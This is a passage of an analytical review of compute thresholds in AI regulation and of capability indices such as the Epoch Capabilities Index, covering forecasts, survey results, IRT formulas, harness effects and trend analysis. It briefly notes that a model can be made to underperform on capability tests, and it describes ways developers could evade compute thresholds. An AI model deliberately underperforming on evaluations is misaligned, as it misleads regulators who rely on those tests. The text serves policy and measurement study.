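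There is no agreed standard for measuring total compute. Heim and Koessler don't think this is critical, because the largest runs grow so fast that small errors soon become irrelevant. That is fair for the policy as a whole, but the method still matters to a company that is 20% below the threshold by one method and 10% above it by another.

Heim and Koessler also claim that outsiders can check the total without seeing trade secrets. Cloud companies know how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, and they don't need to look at the customer's data or code. Ansari (2026) finds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that regulators don't yet do this systematically. The EU's rules and the former US order both relied on developers' own figures, and neither included an independent technical way to verify them.

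Some of the tools for measuring compute exist. Software has identified AI training on shared computers with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who are trying to disguise their work. Billing records don't cover companies that own their chips. Nvidia's H100 chips contain counters that track operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist a dishonest owner. Ansari cites an estimate that purpose-built meters on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

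Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 opinion piece, gives less weight to the risk of cheating. It argues that a company is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, given the good chance of getting caught. This argument is plausible for a large company in a country with working courts, but much weaker for an agreement between rival states, where the party with the most to hide may also own the data centres.

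### A first filter

Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should determine which models regulators are told about and which ones developers must examine closely, but not which safeguards a model ultimately needs. They allow a few precautions based on compute alone, such as strong security, as long as developers can drop them if tests show they are unnecessary. They compare the threshold to the one in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create.

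By this standard the AI Act goes slightly too far, since it requires every developer above the compute threshold to reduce systemic risks. Heim and Koessler think codes of practice could fix this by tying particular safeguards to evaluation results.

They also complain that Hooker's paper lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. This responds well to her objection that a threshold burdens harmless models, because a second stage can release them. It responds poorly to the objection that a threshold misses dangerous models, because those models never reach the second stage unless a regulator finds them some other way. Most of the practical disagreement is therefore about how often capable models will fall below the threshold, which depends on where it is set and how long it stays there.

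### How many models cross the line

As of July 2024, only one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had an officially reported total above 10^25, although outside estimates put GPT-4 and a few others above it too. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many more models would pass this threshold. They started with all the compute that AI companies use and assumed it would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate averages a detailed forecast of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3, with the forecast weighted three times as heavily. They assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

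They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, models in each tenfold size band fairly consistently received about ten times as much compute in total as models in the band below. Since each model in the higher band also used about ten times as much compute, the two bands contained roughly the same number of models. When the largest run grows tenfold, another band of models moves above any fixed compute threshold, while the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run hardly changes.

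Kumar and Manning ran their simulation 1,000 times, varying the growth rate, the division between bands and the share of compute that goes to the largest run. These are the medians, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Year | Total above 10^25 by year's end | Total above 10^26 by year's end | New models that year within 10× of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 14 (7 to 25) |
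| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 15 (6 to 29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 16 (7 to 31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | 15 (7 to 35) |

The paper tested its method on 2020 to 2023, and the true counts all fell inside its intervals. This is weaker evidence than the paper suggests, because the data used to fit the method included those years. The data came from Epoch AI's list of notable models, which leaves out obscure ones, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high.

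The forecast covers a different set of models from those subject to the AI Act. It includes, for example, models that companies offer only in China and image generators that may not count as general-purpose. It leaves out companies that modify somebody else's model and may take on duties as a result.

In April 2025, about 30 public models had used more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and 2 had used more than 10^26. Six of the 30 had come out in the previous two months. If that pace had continued, there would be about 84 by October 2026, which is within the forecast range for the end of that year. This is an extrapolation, because a firm count would need the missing totals for the newest closed models.

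The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has become more cautious without any change in the law, because the largest training runs have grown. In 2024, the threshold was at the frontier. The median forecast is that two models will have passed 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, which would put the threshold two orders of magnitude below the largest runs. Heim and Koessler described even a threshold one order of magnitude below the frontier as very cautious, with the greatest chance of burdening developers whose models turn out to be harmless.

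### Getting under the line

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train capable models, so these models can fall below a threshold even if nobody is trying to avoid it. Developers can also evade a threshold deliberately by arranging their work so that the official total understates the compute they used. They can build on training that somebody else has already done, or rely on more compute when people use the model, which current thresholds don't count. They can also divide the work between providers or countries so that no single record covers all of it.

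Heim and Koessler argue that cutting compute weakens the model. This holds for a model trained from scratch, but not for one that inherits most of its ability from another model. The EU closes part of this gap by counting compute cumulatively. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have closed part of it by counting a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations as a new covered model.

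Moving the computing work to the time of use is harder to deal with, because there may be no extra training to count, although the developer or its customers must pay for the additional computing on every answer. Ansari still considers training thresholds a useful first screen, but thinks they need to be paired with separate controls on how companies run their models.

### Other triggers

The simplest alternative is to keep a compute threshold but adjust it. The Commission can already do this, and Ansari reports a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. It is hard to know whether to raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but a lower threshold covers more companies, including smaller ones. If several years of testing show that models of a certain size are fairly harmless, that is a reason to raise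 it.

The EU AI Act confusingly tells the Commission to consider "increased hardware efficiency" when adjusting the compute threshold. As Heim and Koessler point out, cheaper chips don't make a model trained with 10^25 operations any more dangerous; they only let more people afford to train one. Raising the threshold for that reason would reduce work for companies and regulators but expose society to more risk.

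A threshold could instead follow the largest run, for example by covering every new model within a factor of ten of it. Under Kumar and Manning's forecast, a regulator would then have around 15 new models to deal with each year instead of a growing number. This also fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which refers to the most advanced models. The drawback is that a model can escape scrutiny because somebody else has built a bigger one. If the largest run rises from 10^26 to 10^27, a new model at 5 × 10^25 is no longer covered, though it is no safer than before. Developers would also need to know their rivals' compute totals to work out their own duties.

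Capability tests measure what regulators care about more directly than compute does. They would flag an efficient model like DeepSeek-V3 and could exempt a large but harmless one. However, they can only be run after at least some of the training, small changes in wording can alter the results, and a developer can choose easy tests or make a model underperform. They are also expensive, and Transformer argues that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would put many start-ups out of business, so regulators need a cheaper way to decide which models to test. Effective compute, which adjusts the total for better algorithms, is a possible compromise, but it requires an agreed measure of performance, and Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now.

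A developer's revenue is another possible trigger, and California already combines it with compute. Revenue is easy to audit, better algorithms don't make it obsolete, and high-revenue companies can afford lawyers and safety staff. But a company's revenue doesn't show how dangerous its models are. A new laboratory could train a frontier model with investors' money and almost no sales, and a rich company might publish only small, harmless models. Adding a revenue test to a compute threshold mainly spares smaller developers the burden of compliance, and doesn't help find dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

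Various versions of SB 1047 used a broader combination of criteria, covering models that passed a compute threshold, cost a certain amount to train, or were similarly capable to models at that threshold. Transformer calls this "a bit of a fudge", particularly the last criterion, since a developer has to test its model to find out whether it is covered. The combination may still be the best way to cover dangerous models that a compute threshold misses, because regulators can use compute to identify the obvious cases and still have legal authority over the others.

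### What experts made of thresholds in 2024

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society for their views in September and October 2024. The experts rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Compute thresholds alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
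| Developers that pass one should carry out further risk assessments | 0.97 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems for further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should be defined by training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

The experts supported capability thresholds much more strongly than compute thresholds, at 1.13. They disagreed more about whether some thresholds should use training compute than about any other statement in the survey. In a separate public consultation, 26 of the 45 participants said compute thresholds should not be used alone, 3 thought they were enough, and 4 strongly opposed them.

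These answers broadly support using compute thresholds as a first filter, though with less enthusiasm than Heim and Koessler's paper might suggest. The survey had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea, which may have nudged the experts towards accepting them. Its lead author works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, as Heim and Koessler did when they wrote their paper. The experts also answered before DeepSeek-V3 came out, so they hadn't seen one of the clearer examples of a strong model below the EU's threshold.

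Private-sector participants leaned slightly against using compute to select systems for scrutiny, with a mean of −0.17, while everyone else averaged 0.79. Companies may know better than outsiders how poorly compute tracks danger, but they may also object because they would have to do the paperwork. Only about a fifth of the participants who gave their sector worked in the private sector, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

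## Turning many benchmarks into one capability score

Testing a model directly avoids guessing its capability from its training compute, but any single test is useful only for a while. In Epoch AI's data, the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, got 92% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates a maths competition. GPT-5 got 87% on OTIS Mock AIME in August 2025. Neither test could have measured progress over the whole period, because GSM8K had little room left above GPT-4, and OTIS Mock AIME couldn't separate GPT-4 from Google's weaker Gemini 1.0 Pro, which also got 1%.

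A capability index is meant to get around this problem, known as saturation, by combining tests of different difficulty, so that harder tests still distinguish between models when easier ones no longer can.

### The formula

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) borrows from item response theory, or IRT, a method from educational testing for comparing pupils who took different exams. IRT estimates the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together. A pupil who answers hard questions gets a higher ability estimate, and a question that only able pupils answer gets a higher difficulty estimate. The ECI treats AI models as the pupils and whole benchmarks as the questions:

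score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here score(m, b) is the predicted score of model m on benchmark b, from 0 to 1. C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as capability. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, x is 0 and the predicted score is 0.5.

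Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Predicted score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

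ARC-AGI is better for comparing models close to its difficulty, but WeirdML stays informative over a wider range.

### Comparing two models through a third

Llama 2-70B and GPT-5 had no test in common in the data that Epoch AI published with an earlier version of the index, but GPT-4o mini had taken a test with each of them:

| | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 70% | no score |
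| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | no score | 87% |

Rearranging the formula gives a model's distance from a benchmark's difficulty:

C_m − D_b = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α_b

Suppose, for illustration, that both tests have a slope of 0.17. On GSM8K, Llama 2-70B is 5.0 points above the test's difficulty and GPT-4o mini is 13.6 points above it, so GPT-4o mini is 8.6 points more capable. On the competition test, GPT-4o mini is 15.2 points below the difficulty and GPT-5 is 11.2 points above it, a gap of 26.4. Adding the two gaps puts GPT-5 about 35 points ahead of Llama 2-70B. The full index, which used many more scores, put GPT-5 at 150 and Llama 2-70B at 116.8, a gap of 33.2 points.

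The two difficulties cancel out of this comparison, so nobody has to decide in advance how hard either test is. In the example, GPT-4o mini is 13.6 points above one test and 15.2 below the competition test, so the competition test is an estimated 28.8 points harder.

The size of the gap depends on the slope. With a slope of 0.15, the gap between Llama 2-70B and GPT-5 would be about 40 points, and with 0.20 it would be about 30. To estimate each test's slope from the spread of scores, the index needs many models scored on several of the same tests. It also needs more than one link between models. GPT-4o mini scored near the top of one test and near the bottom of the other, and at both ends a small change in score changes the gap a lot. If it had scored 4% on the competition test instead of 7%, the gap would have been about 38 points, and with 10% it would have been about 33.

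### Where 130 and 150 come from

In their original version, Ho and colleagues started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty discouraged extreme values. Their 1,324 scores covered only about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark.

The scores alone can't determine the zero or the unit of the scale. If every capability and difficulty rises by 10, the differences between them stay the same, and so do the predictions. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero and a unit, which they did by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

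For the published index, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. These models had 1.81 and 2.65 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, so one unit on that scale equals about 24 ECI points. GPT-4.5, at 2.09, converts to 136.7, and Epoch AI's table gave it 136.5. Epoch AI chose 130 and 150 only to put the values in a convenient range.

### What a difference in points means

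Because the score's zero is arbitrary, it makes no sense to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Similarly, 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68° and 50°.

In the formula, ten extra points multiply a model's predicted odds of success by e^(10α_b), which is about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. This multiplier is the same anywhere on the scale, so Epoch AI suggests that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

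*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* doubts that equal steps on the ECI are equal increases in capability, and compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. This objection seems right. The equal steps come from the choice of S-curve, and somebody could stretch the upper part of the scale, change the curve to match and get identical predictions. The scores are therefore much better evidence for the order of the models than for the size of the gaps between them.

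Equal steps on the ECI needn't be equal steps on other measures. When the index came out, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model can complete about half the time. At that rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would be four doublings, or a 16-fold increase.

Very small differences in score probably mean nothing. In the earlier data, GPT-5 got 149.6 at high effort and 150.0 at medium effort, even though the high setting did better on the two maths tests for which the table lists both settings. A low score can also mislead, because a model built for one kind of work may excel at it and still do badly on the index.

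### The current version

Epoch AI now fits the same formula with Bayesian statistics. This method starts from a prior, the range of values considered plausible before seeing the data, and uses the data to narrow it. This gives a range of possible capabilities for each model. Epoch AI publishes the mean and a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% probability of containing the model's capability if the assumptions are right.

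The priors for capability and difficulty are flat and very wide. The slopes have a shared prior, so a benchmark with few scores gets a fairly typical slope unless its data strongly suggest otherwise. The fit does not use release dates, developers or training compute.

The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. If μ is the predicted score, actual scores scatter around it with a standard deviation of

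2 s_b √(μ(1 − μ))

where s_b is the benchmark's scatter at a predicted score of 50%. If s_b is 10 percentage points, the scatter falls to 6 points at a predicted score of 90%. The index can therefore give less weight to a noisy benchmark, which the original method of least squares did not do.

A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, although the fit then uses all its scores. Neither of GPT-4o mini's scores in the example above would count towards the four. The two anchor models have no interval because Epoch AI fixes their values. Uncertainty about where they belong shows up in all the other models' intervals instead.

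*Epoch AI's Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Before the fit, Epoch AI adjusts scores for guessing. On a test with four options per question, where guessing would score 25% on average, a score of 70% becomes (70 − 25)/75, or 60%. Epoch AI makes a similar adjustment when it knows that some of a test's questions are faulty. If a model has several scores on a benchmark from different settings, Epoch AI uses the highest, so the ECI is closer to an estimate of a model's best performance than of what an ordinary user gets.

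### Why splitting a benchmark doubles its weight

Ordinary IRT uses the answers to individual questions, but the ECI uses only each benchmark's overall score because question-level results are often unavailable. MMLU, with about 16,000 questions, therefore enters as one score per model, as a test with a hundred questions would.

Ho and colleagues point out an odd consequence of this. Suppose somebody splits MMLU at random into two halves and publishes them as separate benchmarks. A model that got 80% on the whole test will get about 80% on each half. The fit used to include one squared error for that model on MMLU, and now it includes two of about the same size. The MMLU results therefore count twice as much in the fit, even though the split added no new questions.

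The Bayesian version still works from overall scores, so it has much the same problem. Its list includes ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, and separate entries for two levels of FrontierMath. The newer or higher-level benchmark in each pair is usually harder, so the two aren't interchangeable, but a kind of task published in several editions will still have more influence than one with a single benchmark. Epoch AI doesn't set the weights by hand, but they still depend on decisions about which benchmarks to publish and include.

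### Is ability one number?

The formula gives each model a single capability value for everything from chess puzzles to repairing software. Ho and colleagues say that this is untrue and that they assume it for simplicity. They then check how much accuracy this assumption loses. The formula accounts for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These percentages slightly overstate how well the formula works because they are calculated on the same scores used to fit it.

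Some of the errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

*Epoch AI's Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. The first component captured about half the variance, and its weights were all positive, so a model that does well on one of these benchmarks tends to do well on the others. The second captured only slightly more variance than one would expect from random data. It had positive weights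 for tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights for video, visual physics and very hard maths. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, hence "Claudiness", and GPT-5 scored lowest.

So one number describes the data fairly well, but there are two reasons to discount this. Many of the scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled the gaps using the scores of similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly. The models also span several years. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks. A common factor that is strong across three years of models can therefore be weak among the best models at any one time. In Ho and colleagues' data, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or 5 ECI points. Among models this close, a developer's decision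 to concentrate on coding could easily matter more to a user than the difference in general capability.

Benchmark scores may share a common factor because models have one underlying ability, so that improving it improves everything, or because developers work separately on every skill that customers want, so that unrelated skills rise together. Epoch AI calls these the "deep" and "contingent" explanations. It takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent one, since Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced maths. Benchmark scores look about the same under either explanation, but a high general score suggests ability at skills that nobody has tested or trained for only if the deep explanation is mostly right.

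The four-axis version of the index, published in 2026, gives each test-taker, human or AI, separate scores for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-and-answer tests instead of one overall score. On scientific knowledge, the best AI models score higher than every group of people, including committees of experts. On puzzles, they probably score above the average person but below the experts. The four-axis version also predicted withheld scores much better than a one-axis version did, although some of this improvement probably comes from including people, whose strengths differ so much from those of AI models.

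But the data are barely sufficient for four axes. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the average test-taker has about six. Without added assumptions, repeated runs found different axes. The researchers had to require that experts be at least as good as generalists at everything, and to nudge each new model in a family above the previous one. Even then, four out of ten runs placed some human groups differently. One number is too few to describe these models, but there isn't yet enough data to choose a larger set with much confidence.

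Epoch AI offers a simpler compromise: separate ECIs for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general ECI of 155 might have a maths ECI of 160, which means it does as well at maths as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160.

### Weighted averages

The index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, is much simpler to calculate. It multiplies each test score by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

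index = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + … + w_n s_n

Version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis's index has nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category counts for 25% of the score.

Anyone can trace a model's score to its results on individual tests. Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 47 on the earlier version 4.3 of its index. Astra led by 19.2 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line and has a weight of 10%, so that test contributed about 1.9 points to the 6-point gap. Claude Fable 5.1 also got 53, but it scored higher than Astra on long office projects and scientific programming and lower on command-line work and business automation.

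In an average, going from 85% to 95% on a test adds as much as going from 40% to 50%, whereas in the ECI formula the first improvement adds three times as many points as the second. The weights in an average are also a matter of judgement, and they don't all concern capability. In both versions, 5% of the index depends on how rarely a model gives a false answer when it could have admitted not knowing. That is at least partly a propensity, so a developer could raise the index a little by making a model more cautious.

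### The same model with a new score

An average of benchmark scores doesn't adjust for difficulty, so replacing an easy test with a hard one lowers every model's score. If a model gets 90% on a test with a weight of 10%, and 30% on the test that replaces it, its average falls by 6 points even though the model hasn't changed.

Artificial Analysis revised its index several times in 2026. In August it replaced the AI models that grade some of the answers, which raised scores slightly. Version 4.2, which Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 4 September, added two harder tests of office work and document reading, dropped the saturated science test GPQA Diamond, and doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%. Version 4.3 followed within days, with a harder edition of Terminal-Bench and a new test of business automation. These are scores that Artificial Analysis published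 in July and, for Claude Opus 5, that Artificial Analysis published in August, next to those on version 4.3:

| Model | July or August 2026 | Version 4.3, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 |

A chart that mixed the versions would show a collapse in scores, even though the models hadn't lost any ability. Subtracting a fixed amount doesn't correct this, because the models' scores dropped by different amounts. Fable 5 was 1 point ahead of Sol in July and 3 points ahead in September. Astra was 4 points ahead of Sol on version 4.2 and 6 points ahead on version 4.3, and moved from second place to joint first.

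The ECI handles new tests better, because a hard test gets a high difficulty rating and so doesn't lower the scores of the models that take it. But Epoch AI fits all the data together, so new results can still slightly change the score of a model that nobody has retested. New evidence about either anchor model would shift nearly every other model's score, because the anchors' own scores are fixed.

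### Ratings from votes

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, uses no fixed test. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. On the usual Elo scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 200 about 76%. This is the same S-curve as in the ECI, with an opponent in place of a benchmark. It also has an arbitrary zero, and it can also compare two models that never met, through opponents they have in common.

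A rating gap is easier to interpret than a gap in ECI points because it converts directly into a chance of winning. Votes also can't saturate as a fixed test can, because a better model can always win more often. But the ratings measure which answers people prefer, and a voter may like a confident answer that is wrong or be unable to tell two proofs apart. If most users ask easy questions, the ratings will mostly reflect performance on those. Collecting votes also takes continual effort, while the ECI reuses existing results, which Ho and colleagues point out as an advantage.

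An index can combine these methods. Artificial Analysis uses AI judges to compare models' work on long office projects and calculates Elo ratings from the comparisons. It then converts each rating into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula (Elo − 500)/2000. At that test's weight of 15%, a lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index. The figures 500 and 2000 are also choices, and dividing by a smaller number would have given the same lead more influence.

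### The software around the model

All these methods take the test scores as given, but a score also depends on the harness, the software that passes a task to the model and returns its answers. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games whose rules players must work out themselves. Its score reflects how few moves a player needs compared with people. *ARC Prize's OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for Astra from the same day, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

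With the Standard harness, which is the same for all developers' models, Astra could carry forward only the notes that it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI designed for the model. It preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations instead of cutting them off. The difference was larger than the effect of how much reasoning the model did:

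| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The better result was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000. OpenAI had found something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. The official harness discarded the reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also cut off the oldest part of the history once the conversation grew too long.

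OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its explanation is convincing, and ARC Prize's later results support it. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the other better shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. The Standard score is more useful for ranking developers, but the other is probably better for judging how dangerous a model could be.

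Comparing scores from different harnesses is meaningless. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With both models on that harness, the scores were 62.7% and 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

ARC-AGI-3 isn't one of the ECI's 59 benchmarks, so none of this affected Astra's ECI. If it were included with the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, a score of 62.7% would put Astra about 2 points above the test's difficulty, and 99.9% would put it about 33 points above. Astra's overall estimate would be closer to what its other scores imply, and a score so near the maximum is an imprecise measure of capability. Still, changing only the software would shift this one input by 30 points, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.5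 Sonnet and GPT-5.

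## Reading trends and accelerations from a capability index

Analysts also use capability indices to estimate how fast AI is improving and whether the pace has changed, because one misleading test score has little effect on a trend based on dozens of models. They choose which models to plot, fit a line through the scores, check whether the slope changed at some date, and extend the line into the future. Reasonable analysts make different choices at each step, and their answers can differ widely.

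### Choosing the models

Most analyses keep only models that scored higher than every earlier release. Ho and colleagues found that these record scores rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points.

That interval accounts for scatter around the line but not for the decision to start in 2023. When the researchers added the handful of earlier models, the slope fell to 0.42, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.46. Leaving those models out was reasonable because the early data are sparse, but either interval alone overstates how precisely the slope is known. The choice of benchmarks mattered less. In 100 refits that each dropped some benchmarks at random, the median slope was 0.54.

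A model can also set a record by a tiny margin. In data that Epoch AI used for a trend analysis in September 2026, GPT-5 Pro scores 0.3 points above GPT-5, and the 90% interval for GPT-5 Pro's score is 148.9 to 152.5. GPT-5 Pro may not be better than GPT-5, but it still counts as a new point on the frontier. Frequent releases add more such points, which can make progress look faster than it is.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) repeats its analysis with four kinds of data: record-setting models, the main numbered releases from three large developers, the best score available on each day, and a daily series that rises smoothly between records. Its broad conclusions are the same with all four.

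### One bend or two lines

To test for an acceleration, Ho and colleagues fitted two line segments to the records and estimated the breakpoint from the data. The break fell in April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95. This was just short of the ratio they had required, which was above 2, so they did not count an acceleration as detected. Including models from before 2023 lowers the ratio to about 1.7.

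Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used a similar method on the ECI. It tested 5,000 possible dates for the bend in the trend and chose the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared the two using AIC and BIC, which penalise extra parameters. The bent line had the lower, and therefore better, score on both (43.6 against 48.8 on AIC, 47.0 against 50.4 on BIC). But the fit used only 17 record-setting models. When Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the data, the ratio of the slopes ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 and the date of the bend from March 2023 to August 2024 (90% intervals). This is decent evidence that progress sped up, but much weaker evidence that its rate doubled.

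OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, slightly after that whole range of dates. Yet Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis attributes the change to reasoning models. Instead of one line with a bend, it fits two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest:

| Analysis | Slower pace (ECI points a year) | Faster pace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, one break | 8.4 | 16.5 | 1.95 |
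| Epoch AI, one bend | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 |
| Epoch AI, two separate lines | 6 | 14 | about 2.2 |

(The figures for Ho and colleagues are converted at 24 ECI points to one of their units.)

Fitting separate lines allows for a sudden jump as well as a change of slope. On the day the first reasoning models came out, their line was already 4.7 points above the other line, or about nine months of progress at the slower pace. Epoch AI's earlier method couldn't represent a jump because it required the two segments to meet. Connected segments can only reach the higher level if the steeper one starts earlier. Extended backwards, the reasoning line crosses the other in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed. The April date may therefore be partly a by-product of joining the segments.

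Non-reasoning models seem to have sped up too, so the matter isn't settled in favour of reasoning models. In Epoch AI's table, the highest score among non-reasoning models rose by 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year combines an almost flat year with a fast one. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points in either direction, so the flat year may be partly noise, but a real change in early 2024 would also produce this pattern.

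The labels are also rough, because Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the split is partly between old and new models. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers began using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer at around the same time, so a change in slope can't show which mattered.

Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. On three of them, two separate lines predicted withheld data best. The fourth, an index built from the WeirdML tasks, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suspects that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. The other three measures rely heavily on maths and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

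### What an alarm is worth

Ho and colleagues also tested how well their method would detect a future acceleration. They simulated models that improved steadily until 2027 and then twice as fast, gave them noisy scores on invented benchmarks, and fitted the index to those scores. When noise was moderate and all models sped up, the method detected the change within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

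In simulations with no acceleration, the method still detected one 38% of the time on average. This false positive rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the data.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

P(real | alarm) = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the prior probability of an acceleration, d is the share of real accelerations that the method detects, and f is the false alarm rate. Suppose that p is 10%, d is 90% and f is 38%. Out of 1,000 tests, 100 would involve a real acceleration, and 90 of those would set off the alarm. The other 900 tests would produce 342 false alarms. Only 90 of the 432 alarms, or 21%, would be real.

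The answer depends heavily on p and f:

| Probability before the test | 14% false alarms | 38% false alarms | 54% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | 21% | 16% |
| 30% | 73% | 50% | 42% |
| 50% | 87% | 70% | 63% |

Even if the method detected every real acceleration, an alarm at the average false alarm rate would raise the probability of one from 10% to only 23%. The absence of an alarm is more informative because it lowers the probability from 10% to just under 2%, if the method does detect nine out of ten real accelerations. Ho and colleagues recommend using the alarm to flag cases for further investigation, alongside other evidence.

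An alarm with a fixed threshold also discards information. A ratio of 1.95 does not trigger it and 2.05 would, though the two results are practically the same. It is better to report the ratio with its interval.

### One company's models

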